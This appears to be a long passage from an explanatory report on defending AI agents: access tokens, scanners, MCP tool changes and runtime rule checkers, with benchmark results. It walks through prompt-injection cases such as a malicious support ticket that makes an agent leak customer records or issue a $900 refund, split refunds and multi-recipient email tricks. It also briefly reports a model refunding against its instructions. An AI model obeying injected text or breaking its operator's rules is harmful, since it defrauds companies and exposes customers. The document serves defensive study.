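Ravindran and Deochake also gave the same facts to a language model and to a conventional program that used risk scores. Both matched the logic rules when they had evidence from the controlled tests. When the conventional program also had source code, it rejected every malicious tool but also five of the eight benign ones.

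### When two good tools make a bad combination

ToolGuardian makes a second decision while the agent is working, when it can take the task and the earlier calls into account. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on 20 scenarios, 12 single calls and eight short workflows (parts of the paper give seven workflows). The single calls included listing files and deleting system files. The workflows included reading a local project and then changing something on a remote service.

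All three versions decided all 20 scenarios correctly. But Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they take the perfect score as evidence that the software follows its specification, not that it would cover real deployments. The workflows are also short, while a real agent may pass data through many steps before sending it anywhere.

Without the rules about combinations, the conventional program still judged every individual call correctly but allowed four harmful workflows. A more heavily simplified version scored 60%. The language model scored 75% without its explicit rules, wrongly blocking four scenarios and wrongly allowing one.

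One of their examples closely resembles the support agent. One tool reads records from a database, and another updates projects on GitHub, an outside service. Both pass vetting because neither can, by itself, both read sensitive data and send it out. The runtime rule blocks a workflow that reads the database and then updates GitHub.

A posture graph of an agent with both tools would also show this path. Fixing it at configuration would mean removing or narrowing one of the tools, whereas the runtime rule leaves both in place.

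### A report or a refusal

A scanner that reports a dangerous path leaves it open until someone acts. Akamai's product, for example, is read-only by default, and customers choose where to add blocking. An admission gate blocks agents and tools that fail its checks from being deployed or installed. For the support agent, a gate could block any configuration that combines access to strangers' tickets, the full customer table and outgoing email.

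The gate has to be the only way into production. If a developer can start the same agent from a laptop with a copied credential, its refusal to deploy the agent has no effect. The gate also blocks legitimate work when a scanner raises a false alarm, and false alarm rates can be high. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared detectors on agent skills, packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. A simple trained text classifier caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. Cisco's scanner flagged 1.1% of harmless skills but caught only 2.5% of malicious ones.

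Suppose 10 skills in a catalogue of 1,000 are malicious. At those rates, the classifier would block nine or ten of them along with about 618 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner would block about 11 harmless skills and probably none of the malicious ones.

Combining scanners doesn't easily solve the problem, because they tend to flag different things. In *After the Party* (2026), at least one of three scanners flagged 24,148 of 61,990 skills, but all three flagged only 446. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would let most flagged skills through, while blocking on any one warning would reject more than a third of the catalogue. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found similarly weak agreement and concluded that a single scanner is a poor basis for deciding what to block.

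An admission gate is more dependable when it checks facts that software can read exactly, such as whether the agent can email any address. Judging whether unfamiliar code is malicious is better left to further testing or human review.

### Changes after the scan

An agent or tool can also change after it passes its check. In a rug pull, a provider gets approval for a harmless tool and then makes it harmful. *ETDI* (2025) explains that MCP clients typically don't fetch and check a tool's full definition again on each use, so a changed tool may keep its old approval.

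*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses. Many of these changes were probably harmless, since even a reworded description counts. More worryingly, 370 servers kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so changes to those don't appear in the data.

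The rate is lower over a shorter period. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of server records changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. Bharti included servers that had never published a second version, whereas Kraishan's 51.1% excludes them and covers up to a year of history.

Pinning a tool's version doesn't guarantee that its behavior stays the same either. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses although their recorded versions hadn't changed. None of these changes was a confirmed attack. Three of the tools belonged to a weather service, where answers are expected to change. Another three changed their error messages after a reinstall, apparently because of an unpinned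 library, which could also introduce a malicious change.

### How much continuous scanning helps

Scanning more often shortens this delay but does not remove it. If a company scans every hour and a change comes at a random time, the change goes unseen for 30 minutes on average. At the earlier rate of 50 records a second, an agent that starts leaking immediately could leak 90,000 records in that time, if the table holds that many, and the company would still have to make the repair after the scan.

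A company can do better for its own agents by scanning whenever someone changes a setting, or by blocking each change until it passes the check. Outside servers are harder to monitor because their operators can change them without notice. For registry descriptions, Bharti recommends a new check whenever the text's hash (a short digital fingerprint) changes, plus regular sweeps of the whole catalogue. Prioritizing servers that changed often in the past works poorly. When only 5% of servers could be rechecked, this approach caught only about 20% of the description changes among servers already seen, and it can't rank new servers, which have no history.

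A client could also compare a tool's definition with the approved version before every call. This would reveal changes to the definition but not to the code behind it, which a remote server's operator can replace without changing the definition.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested how tools behave at the time of use. ProbeID records a trusted tool's responses to test inputs, then compares them with the current tool's responses. They ran an agent on 16 tasks after replacing some of its tools with altered copies under the same names. The agent received false values in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. ProbeID raised no false alarms on genuine tools, but each check took about 500 test calls.

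Two altered tools passed every time because none of the test inputs triggered their changed behaviour. A tool that returned correct answers while secretly copying data elsewhere would also pass. The experiment didn't include tools that detect a test and behave correctly only during it.

Even perfect, constant scanning would not prevent the support agent from paying a fraudulent refund, because the company wants the agent to issue refunds. Someone could falsely report a broken parcel and receive $90 without changing any settings, so a scan would give the same result before and after the payment. The company can reduce the possible loss beforehand by setting a low refund limit, but deciding whether a customer should receive a refund requires information that exists only once the ticket arrives.

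## What can identity and access policy prevent?

A company can grant an agent authority after a ticket arrives, so access policy can use information that a configuration scan never has, such as which customer wrote the ticket. The policy can then limit the agent to that customer's account while it works on the ticket.

### From login to account record

Suppose a customer signs in to the company's help site and files a ticket about a late parcel. The agent needs the customer's record from a separate account service. With OAuth, the service accepts an access token, a digital pass from an authorization server that it trusts. One possible sequence is:

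1. The customer signs in through OpenID Connect, a login standard that extends OAuth. The support application receives signed proof of the customer's identity and an access token.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server.
3. The support application sends the server the customer's token and the agent's credential, and requests a new token for the account service. This step is called token exchange.
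4. The server checks whether this agent may act for this customer, then issues the new token.
5. The application attaches the token to the agent's tool call. The model never needs to see the token, so a ticket can't talk the model into revealing it.
6. The account service checks the token and either returns the record or refuses.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the service can refuse |
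|---|---|---|
| Subject | The customer | Requests for anyone else's account |
| Actor | The support agent | Requests from agents it doesn't accept |
| Audience | The account service | Tokens meant for another service |
| Scope | Read account | Changes to the account |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Later requests |

The subject field has an effect only if the service checks it. A scope of "read account" doesn't specify which account, so a service that checks only the scope would let the agent read every customer's record with a valid token. Token exchange can also produce a token that names only the customer, in which case the service can't distinguish the agent's requests from the customer's own.

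For the second step, the agent could use a stored key, but so could anyone who copies it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists SPIFFE as an alternative. SPIFFE is a framework for giving running programs, or workloads, their own cryptographic identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about a program, such as which machine and account it runs on, before issuing a short-lived credential.

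SPIFFE can keep an impostor program from posing as the support agent. It doesn't help against prompt injection. A malicious ticket changes the text the model reads but not the program, so the hijacked agent passes the same checks and receives the same credential.

The Model Context Protocol also uses OAuth. Booth and colleagues describe it as the protocol's main method of authorising agents' access, and say the specification follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. The 2025 specification made authorisation optional, but if an MCP server used it, the client had to name that server when requesting a token, and the server had to reject tokens issued for any other. The server also couldn't forward the client's token to another service, so a refund server that called a payment company needed a separate token for that call. These rules covered connections over HTTP. A server on the user's machine would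 usually take its credentials from its local environment, often a stored key.

### Roles and attributes

The authorization server and the account service both need rules. Role-based rules attach permissions to a job. For example, anything with the role "support agent" may read customer accounts. These rules are easy to write and review, but they grant the same access for every ticket.

Attribute-based rules also depend on facts about the request. A rule could let the agent read an account only if the account belongs to the customer in the token and that customer has an open ticket. The agent's access then changes from ticket to ticket without anyone editing its role. Next Generation Access Control is a standard of this type that Booth and colleagues consider suitable for agents because it supports delegation and can update policy in response to events.

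Attribute rules are only as reliable as the attributes they check. If staff never close old tickets, the agent keeps access to those customers' accounts. If the agent can reopen tickets, an injected instruction could make it reopen one to regain access. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the attributes that control its access.

### Whose account does the agent use?

The sequence above combines the agent's identity with the customer's. Many companies take a simpler approach and give the agent its own account or let it use the account of the employee who set it up.

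| The agent uses | What it can reach | Whom the log names | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own account | Whatever any of its users might need | The agent | Users can obtain actions that they couldn't perform themselves |
| Its creator's account | Whatever the creator can reach | The creator | It inherits access that has nothing to do with its job |
| Authority delegated by the current user | What both the agent and the user may do | Both | It needs a signed-in user, and some users have broad access |

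The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a scenario that shows the first weakness. An organisation gives a patching agent broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider tells the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. Like the compiler at Tymshare, the agent is a confused deputy. It deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group.

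Delegated authority would close this route. If A stands for a set of permitted actions, the agent may do only what lies in both sets:

$$A_{\text{effective}} = A_{\text{agent}} \cap A_{\text{user}}$$

The insider can't delete firewall logs, so the agent can't delete them on the insider's behalf.

When an agent uses an employee's account, the record also becomes misleading. The OpenID Foundation (2026) reports, from its members' experience, that insurance companies have agents deciding claims while signed in as human adjusters, so the logs show the adjuster making each decision. Private equity firms have given assistants their partners' credentials to examine documents for mergers. These accounts don't show how common the practice is, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls credential sharing with agents a common pattern. It also describes coding agents that run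 on an employee's computer with all of that employee's local access. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

Delegation gives the support agent the authority of the person who started the task, so it works well against prompt injection when that person also wrote the ticket. An attacker who files a malicious ticket then gets an agent that can access only the attacker's own account. Delegation fails if an employee with access to every account asks the agent to summarise the day's tickets, because the agent reads the attacker's text while acting with the employee's authority.

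Some tasks have no single user who can delegate access to the agent. A ticket sent by ordinary email involves no login, and the sender's address may be forged. The company could let the agent answer general questions from such tickets and require a login before it opens an account. Other tasks involve several users. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent can act for more than one party within a single task. If two customers dispute a shared order, limiting the agent to what both may access could leave it with nothing useful, while giving it everything that either may access would let it show one customer the other's data.

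Agents also pass work to other agents, ideally with less authority at each handover. For example, the support agent might give a refund agent permission to refund one order but not to read the account. Transaction tokens are a proposed way to carry information about that authority along a chain of services. *Txn-Tokens* (2024), a draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, lets a service in the chain request a replacement token with more context. The draft calls for caution about which replacements to allow, because a token would offer little protection if any service could expand the authority it grants.

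### How long a revoked token keeps working

Whether a company can immediately cancel a hijacked agent's access depends on how services check its tokens. Many tokens carry a digital signature that a service can verify without contacting the authorization server. This saves time on every request, but checking the signature doesn't show whether the token has been cancelled. Packt's *Managing tokens*, a chapter on the access management software Keycloak, warns that applications may keep accepting an invalidated token until it expires.

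Suppose the authorization server issues a 60-minute token and the company revokes it at minute 10. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it for another 50 minutes. If the agent makes one call a second and each call returns 50 customer records, the three main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Longest use after revocation | Records lost after revocation | Requests to the authorization server per hour |
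|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, local check | 50 minutes | 150,000 | 1 |
| Five-minute tokens, local check | Almost 5 minutes | Up to 15,000 | 12 |
| 60-minute token, live check on every call | None, once the server records the revocation | 0 | About 3,600 |

The figures are illustrative and assume that the table holds enough records. If the leak began when the server issued the token, the agent had also taken 30,000 records before minute 10, and no revocation method can recover them.

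Five-minute tokens prevent at least 90% of the later loss and add only 11 requests an hour, which is a worthwhile tradeoff. They work only if the authorization server also stops issuing replacements. Applications often hold a longer-lived refresh token for obtaining new access tokens, and if the company forgets to revoke it, the agent keeps renewing its access every five minutes.

Live checks apply access changes faster, but they delay each call and create a new point of failure. If the policy service goes down, the company must either halt the agent's work or let calls through unchecked. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the access control vendor Permit.io, describes both options as harmful. A company can mix the designs. The support agent could look up delivery dates with a five-minute token, while every refund requires a live check. If the policy service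 fails, customers can still check delivery dates, but refunds must wait.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way for a security tool to have an authorization server revoke all of a user's tokens, so that staff would not have to find each one during an incident. A service that never contacts the authorization server would still accept the tokens until they expired.

Short lifetimes also limit what a thief can do with a copied token. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. In 2025, thieves used stolen tokens against customers of Salesloft's Drift chatbot. NIST recommends using a standard such as DPoP to tie each token to a key that the rightful holder keeps, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Again, this doesn't constrain a hijacked agent, because its application holds the key and uses it as designed.

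### A fresh check of a broad permission

In the Australian Signals Directorate's support-ticket scenario, permission decisions were cached, and the scheduling component that the attacker compromised had far more access than scheduling requires. The agencies' advice to make a fresh decision on every request addresses the caching but doesn't reduce the component's access.

If the organisation had followed only that advice, the attacker's first request for account data would still have succeeded. The component had broad permission, so a fresh check would have allowed the request. Once someone noticed the attack and withdrew the permission, fresh checks would have blocked the next call.

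If the component had been permitted only to read and change appointments, the service would have refused the request for account data before anyone knew of the attack, even if it relied on a cached access decision. Separate credentials for the billing and refund agents would have made it harder for the attacker to reach them next. The agencies recommend all of these measures, and the scenario is a good argument for narrowing access before investing in faster checks.

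### A permitted action for the wrong purpose

Now suppose the company has set up access correctly, so the support agent has its own identity, acts for the signed-in customer and uses five-minute tokens. The customer falsely reports that a $40 parcel never arrived, and the agent refunds it. Every check passes because the token is genuine and the agent is allowed to refund this order. Access policy can't establish whether the customer is owed the money.

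OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there. The system will often allow those other actions anyway. Human employees can misuse their access too, but an agent may also follow instructions contained in the documents it reads, which employees don't usually do.

One answer is to make the authority narrower. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that authority should match the task, the resource and the time required. In its example, an acquisition specialist can reach several document repositories, but an agent that summarises documents from one of them may need only read access to a particular dataset. For the support agent, the company could issue authority for one ticket, covering one customer's account, a refund of one order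 up to the price paid, and email to that customer:

| What the agent attempts | With general support access | With authority for one ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Email another customer's records to the attacker | Allowed | Refused |
| Refund $900 on a $40 order | Allowed | Refused |
| Refund $40 for a parcel that did arrive | Allowed | Allowed |

An ordinary OAuth scope is typically a label such as "issue refunds", which is too coarse to limit a refund to a particular order and amount. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets an application request more detailed permissions. The request could include the order number and maximum amount, which the refund service must then enforce.

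The gain is large because the attacks in the first two rows, both from the $900 ticket at the beginning, no longer work. The attack in the third row still works, but the company can lose at most $40 per order.

Narrow authority takes work to define because someone has to decide in advance what each kind of task requires, and agents are useful partly because they work out for themselves how to do a task. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what actions an agent will need. If the permissions are too tight, the agent fails on legitimate work. For example, a customer who accidentally opened two accounts and wants to merge them would need a person's help if the agent could access only one. If staff respond to such failures by adding permissions, the agent may end up with general access again.

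The company also needs a trustworthy way to identify the task. If the model reads the ticket and then requests the permissions it thinks it needs, the attacker can influence the request, for example by claiming in the ticket that the problem affects all customers and the agent must open the whole table. It's safer for ordinary software to set the limits from the login and the order database before the model reads anything. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises against letting agents change their own privileges.

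Even careful limits leave two further problems. Booth and colleagues note that an agent could combine data from several sources into something more sensitive than any one of them, which the user may not be entitled to see. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authority might get around its limits by exploiting a vulnerability or coming across a forgotten credential. For example, an agent whose token is limited to one account could use an administrator's key stored in a file it can read.

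### What NIST has proposed so far

NIST is trying to find out how far existing identity standards can handle these cases. In the project's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products, followed by a practice guide. The project would cover identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people they act for, logging their actions and tracking where their data came from. The possible uses are office work, security analysis and software development. Booth and colleagues postpone work on external agents from untrusted sources, so the first stage would not cover a customer's own shopping agent contacting the company's help desk.

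*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of them. The August blog post also took its topics from the public comments. Most are familiar failures: shared credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access and agents running under employees' local accounts. The remaining concern is that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without thinking. NIST says that identity specialists have faced these problems for decades and that agents' speed and scale make them worse.

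In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets say each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. The tenets extend to consumer uses, where a company may have no control over the agent's identity. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

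The demonstration has not yet taken place. In November 2026, the page for NCCoE's project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term US federal agencies now use for AI). FedScoop reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration in software development and operations. Until the demonstration produces results, the tenets are well-informed design advice, without evidence of how much harm they prevent in a working system.

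### When an access check is runtime enforcement

An access check counts as runtime enforcement if it comes between the agent's tool call and the action, and can refuse the action. The account service's check of each request meets this test, but issuing a token doesn't, because the agent may not yet have chosen what to do with the token.

The check may still rely on an old decision. When a service accepts a 60-minute token at minute 40 based on its signature, it enforces a decision the authorization server made 40 minutes earlier. With a live check, a policy decision point can consider the current request, including the order, the amount and any earlier refunds. A rule that limits the agent to one refund per order, up to the price paid, is then both an access rule and a runtime rule.

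Where the check runs affects what it can prevent. A check inside the refund service covers every route to that service, including a request from a command shell that bypasses the company's gateway. But each service usually handles only its own requests. The account service has no information about where the agent will send a record, and the mail service has no information about which records the agent has read. Neither can enforce a rule against emailing outsiders after reading private data unless something links the read to the email.

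## How can a fixed rule stop a tool call?

A program that receives every tool call before it runs can link the read to the email, because it can remember the first when it checks the second. For a single refund, such a program works in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call, so the request reaches the checking program before the refund system.
2. It normalises the arguments, which means converting them to a standard form. "$200", "200.00" and 20,000 cents all become the same amount.
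3. It compares the tool, the arguments and any stored history with the policy and reaches a decision.
4. It passes an allowed call to the refund system. Otherwise it returns a refusal to the agent or holds the call for a person.
5. It records the call, the decision, the version of the policy and the result.

Careless normalisation can defeat the check. Suppose the email tool takes its recipients as one line of text, and the rule only checks that the customer's address appears in that line. An agent following an injected instruction could write the customer's address, a comma and the attacker's address, and the rule would allow it. The program should split the line into separate addresses and check each one, including those in the copy fields. It should then pass on the list it checked and discard the original text, because the mail system might split that text differently.

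### What a check can see from each place

| Where the check sits | What it can examine | What never passes through it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Tool names, arguments, the conversation and earlier calls | Tools the developer didn't connect to it, and tools on the model provider's servers |
| MCP gateway | Names and arguments of calls to the servers behind it | Built-in tools and direct connections to other services |
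| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network connections on the agent's machine | Whatever a remote service does after an allowed connection |
| Network exit | Destinations and amounts of data, but contents only if it can decrypt them | Changes to local files, and traffic that leaves from another network |
| Protected service | Every request to that service, along with its own current data | Calls to other services |

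*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) presents a rule checker that can run either in the agent's code or in a separate proxy. A developer can add it to the agent as a library with a few lines of code. The user of a finished product can instead redirect its model and MCP connections to the proxy without changing the product. But the proxy can't check tools built into the product, because their calls never leave it. For example, a coding agent could delete files with its built-in file editor without the proxy receiving the call.

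A shell tool causes trouble for both versions. The agent might call it once to run a script, and the check would cover only that command, while the script could open a hundred files. A sandbox covers the script too, because the operating system handles its file and network requests. But it can't distinguish a $9 refund from a $900 one, since both look like an encrypted connection to the same server. A network exit usually has the same problem. It can also let stolen data out to a permitted destination, such as a mail provider where the attacker also has an account.

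A company can make up for this by combining controls at several places. If the network exit lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway, and only the gateway holds the refund credential, a script has no other route to the refund system. The network exit needs no rules about refunds because it only has to make the gateway unavoidable, which is one of the requirements for a reference monitor.

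Arcjet's commercial product checks calls from within the agent's code. Help Net Security reports that its policies use Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent rule engine, and that security staff can change them without redeploying the application. The product can check a call's input before it runs and its result afterwards. It can also collect agent activity through existing monitoring software without code changes, but it enforces policies through integrations with agent frameworks. A company may therefore see an agent's calls in Arcjet before it can block any of them. Help Net Security's article relays the vendor's description and includes no test of how well the rules work.

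### If no decision arrives

If the checking program crashes, times out or receives arguments it can't parse, a check that fails open lets the call through, while one that fails closed blocks it. Attackers can exploit a check that fails open. For example, an oversized argument that crashes the checker would let the refund through.

Failing closed delays honest customers, but for refunds and outside email the delay usually does less harm than letting a bad call through. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for running agents under a host application's control, also lists failing closed among the safeguards for irreversible actions, but it claims no formal guarantee of safety.

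Some designs fail closed automatically. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so a new tool stays unusable until a rule allows it. Agent-C, which checks sequences of calls, releases a call only after a logic solver confirms that it fits the rules, so the call doesn't run if the solver times out. With Arcjet, the application's code determines what happens when no decision comes back, and the check may fail open if the developer overlooks that case.

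### A refund policy for the support agent

A short policy for the support agent might look like this:

```
allow refund  if  amount is above $0 and at most $200
              and recipient is the ticket's owner
allow email   if  every recipient is the owner's registered address
block every other refund or email
```

The ticket's owner comes from the customer's login, and the registered address comes from the customer database. The model proposes an amount and a recipient, and ordinary software compares them with those records. The agent must not be able to edit the registered address or any other attribute that controls access.

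| Attempted call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $900 to the ticket's owner | Block | The amount is over $200 |
| Refund $150 to someone else's card | Block | The recipient doesn't own the ticket |
| Email customer records to an outside address | Block | The address isn't the registered one |
| Email customer records to the attacker's own registered address | Allow | The attacker owns the ticket |
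| Refund $190 for a parcel that did arrive | Allow | The amount and recipient are both acceptable |

The policy stops both calls from the original $900 ticket. It still needs the limit on account lookups, because the email rule alone lets an attacker have other customers' records sent to himself.

An attacker can also split the refund into smaller ones. If he asks for five refunds of $190, the policy allows all five because each is below $200 and goes to the ticket's owner. He collects $950, more than the amount demanded in the original ticket.

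To stop this, the program has to remember earlier refunds. Suppose the company adds a daily limit of $300 per customer. If T is the total already refunded to that customer today and a is the amount of the new request, the rule is

$$T + a \le 300$$

The first refund brings the total to $190 and passes. The second would bring it to $380, so the program blocks it, along with the other three. The agent could still obtain another $110, so this customer can take at most $300 in a day. Someone with ten accounts could take $3,000, so the company may want a limit across all customers as well. The $300 limit also means that an honest customer with two broken $190 items would have to wait a day or ask a person for help.

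### Changes between the check and the refund

The daily limit can fail if two refund requests arrive at the same moment. Both checks might read a total of $0 and allow a $190 refund each, so $380 leaves the account. To prevent this, the program has to check the total and add the new amount to it in one indivisible step before it sends the refund. If the refund fails, the program subtracts the amount from the total.

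If the refund system doesn't respond, the program can't tell whether the money moved, so it should keep counting the amount until the outcome is confirmed. Any retry should carry the same reference number so that the refund system can detect the repeat and pay only once.

Other people can also change the facts between the check and the action. A staff member might refund the same order a second before the agent does, or the customer might register a new email address. Agent-C can look up facts such as an order's payment method, but *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* assumes no other process changes this data while the system runs. That assumption would often be wrong at a busy support desk.

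The refund service can handle such changes better because it can recheck the order in the same database transaction that pays the refund. It makes the final check on the payment, while the gateway can still apply the rule linking a database read to a later email.

### Rules about single calls

The author of the support policy knows in advance what the agent's job is. Progent has to handle whatever someone asks of a general assistant, so a language model writes a new policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

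1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading emails and sending Slack messages.
3. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent obeys and calls the email tool. No rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

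The injected text might also trick the policy-writing model into allowing the email tool. Progent therefore uses a solver to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If the new policy would allow any additional call, someone has to approve it. In the example, this applies to the wider policy in step 2 but not to the narrower one in step 3.

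Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material agents read during banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o and no defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. Progent reduced this to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

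These tests approved every request for wider permissions, as a careless user would, so the solver's warnings had no effect. The low rates therefore reflect how well the model wrote the policies. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval. After each tool call, Progent makes an extra model call to check whether the policy may need updating and, if so, another to write the update.

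Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. Progent doesn't cover attacks that need only the permissions of the user's own task. A false claim about a missing parcel is such an attack, because the agent needs the refund tool for honest claims.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check and a response. In one example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning his son. The transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If the agent has picked a new colleague who is also called Bob, it has to ask the user before it can pay. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or have a model reconsider.

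Wang and colleagues tested their rules for coding agents on prompts that cover 25 kinds of vulnerability. The rules prevented unsafe code from running in over 90% of cases, and the checks added only milliseconds.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that gives its rules more information about context. Before deployment, a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and known attacks. A solver then searches for any combination of facts that would satisfy the rules but violate a stated safety requirement, and people review the result. The rules then stay fixed. When the agent proposes a call, ActGov fills in a short record about it and applies the rules to that record. The record includes whether the call sends data outside and whether an address came from the user, from a trusted tool result or from text an attacker could have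 written.

Software can fill in the first entry by itself, but a language model has to identify where some arguments came from. An attacker who causes a wrong answer at that step could get a harmful call approved even though the solver found no fault in the rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and try to limit it by restricting the model to a short list of answers.

ActGov was tested on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. Across four models, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 3.6% to 11.1% of the time without ActGov and at most 0.7% with it. On AgentDojo, the success rate fell from 3.1–6.9% to zero. The undefended agents already resisted most of these attacks, even with the older GPT-4o mini, so ActGov had much less to prevent than Progent did in its own test. The two tests may also have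 used attacks of different strength.

### Rules about sequences of calls

Like the daily refund limit, many business rules depend on earlier calls. Agent-C has a small language for stating such rules. One of its rules for a shop allows an agent to open an order only if an earlier call identified the customer and that customer owns the order. Another allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

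The refund rule applied in one test in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, where a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

When a proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another call. If Agent-C can access the model's token probabilities, it can replace only part of the call. Commercial providers don't expose all of these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

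*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tested this on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. It also added 17 scenarios for each business in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. The retail results were:

| Agent and defence | Ordinary runs that followed the rules | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Harmful goals achieved in the added scenarios |
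|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93% | 77% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Restrictions increase the number of completed tasks partly because a task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the rules. A run that achieves the goal but skips the identity check scores nothing. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (39%) than with Agent-C (36%). The comparison between the two systems also depends on how well Agent-C's developers translated the shop's policies into AgentSpec's language.

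An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 333 seconds on average without a defence, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. AgentSpec's extra 76 seconds are hard to reconcile with an overhead of milliseconds, unless that overhead covers only the check itself. When a call is refused, the agent tries something else, and each new attempt takes time.

Agent-C can't enforce every rule its language can express. For example, a rule can require the agent to close every file it opens. If the agent tries to end the session with a file still open, Agent-C can mark the run as an error but can't guarantee that the agent will ever close the file. Schneider's result about halting monitors predicts this limit.

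### Rules about where data came from

The support policy checked only the recipient, so it allowed the attacker to receive other customers' records at his own address. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the agent copies or combines it. A label can record who may read the data and whether an outsider could have written it.

Suppose Ann's account record has the label "Ann and staff" and Ben's has "Ben and staff". If the agent writes a message using both, only people who may read both sources may read the message:

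$$\text{readers}(\text{message}) = \text{readers}(\text{Ann's record}) \cap \text{readers}(\text{Ben's record})$$

Only staff are in both sets, so the program blocks the message if the agent tries to email it to Ann. The program doesn't need to find Ben's name or card number in the text. A message using only Ann's record can still go to Ann.

Labels can also restrict what an outsider's text may influence. The ticket would have the label "untrusted", and a rule could prevent untrusted text from determining an email's recipient. The agent could quote the ticket in its reply but couldn't take the recipient's address from it.

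FIDES, from Microsoft, applies both kinds of label while the agent runs. Shi and colleagues point out that someone first has to label every data source. If a shared folder of customer exports is labeled "public", FIDES would let the agent email its contents to anyone. If every source is labeled "staff only", the agent couldn't send Ann a reply about her own order.

CaMeL also separates trusted from untrusted data, but it fixes the steps of the task, and what data passes between them, beforehand from the user's request alone. If the user asks for a ticket summary to be emailed to a manager, the steps are to read the ticket, summarise it and email the manager. The ticket's text can affect the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the customer table to someone else.

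This works less well when the agent has to read something before it can determine the steps, as with the to-do list in Progent's example, where the user's request doesn't mention Slack. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent needs only a check in front of the tools.

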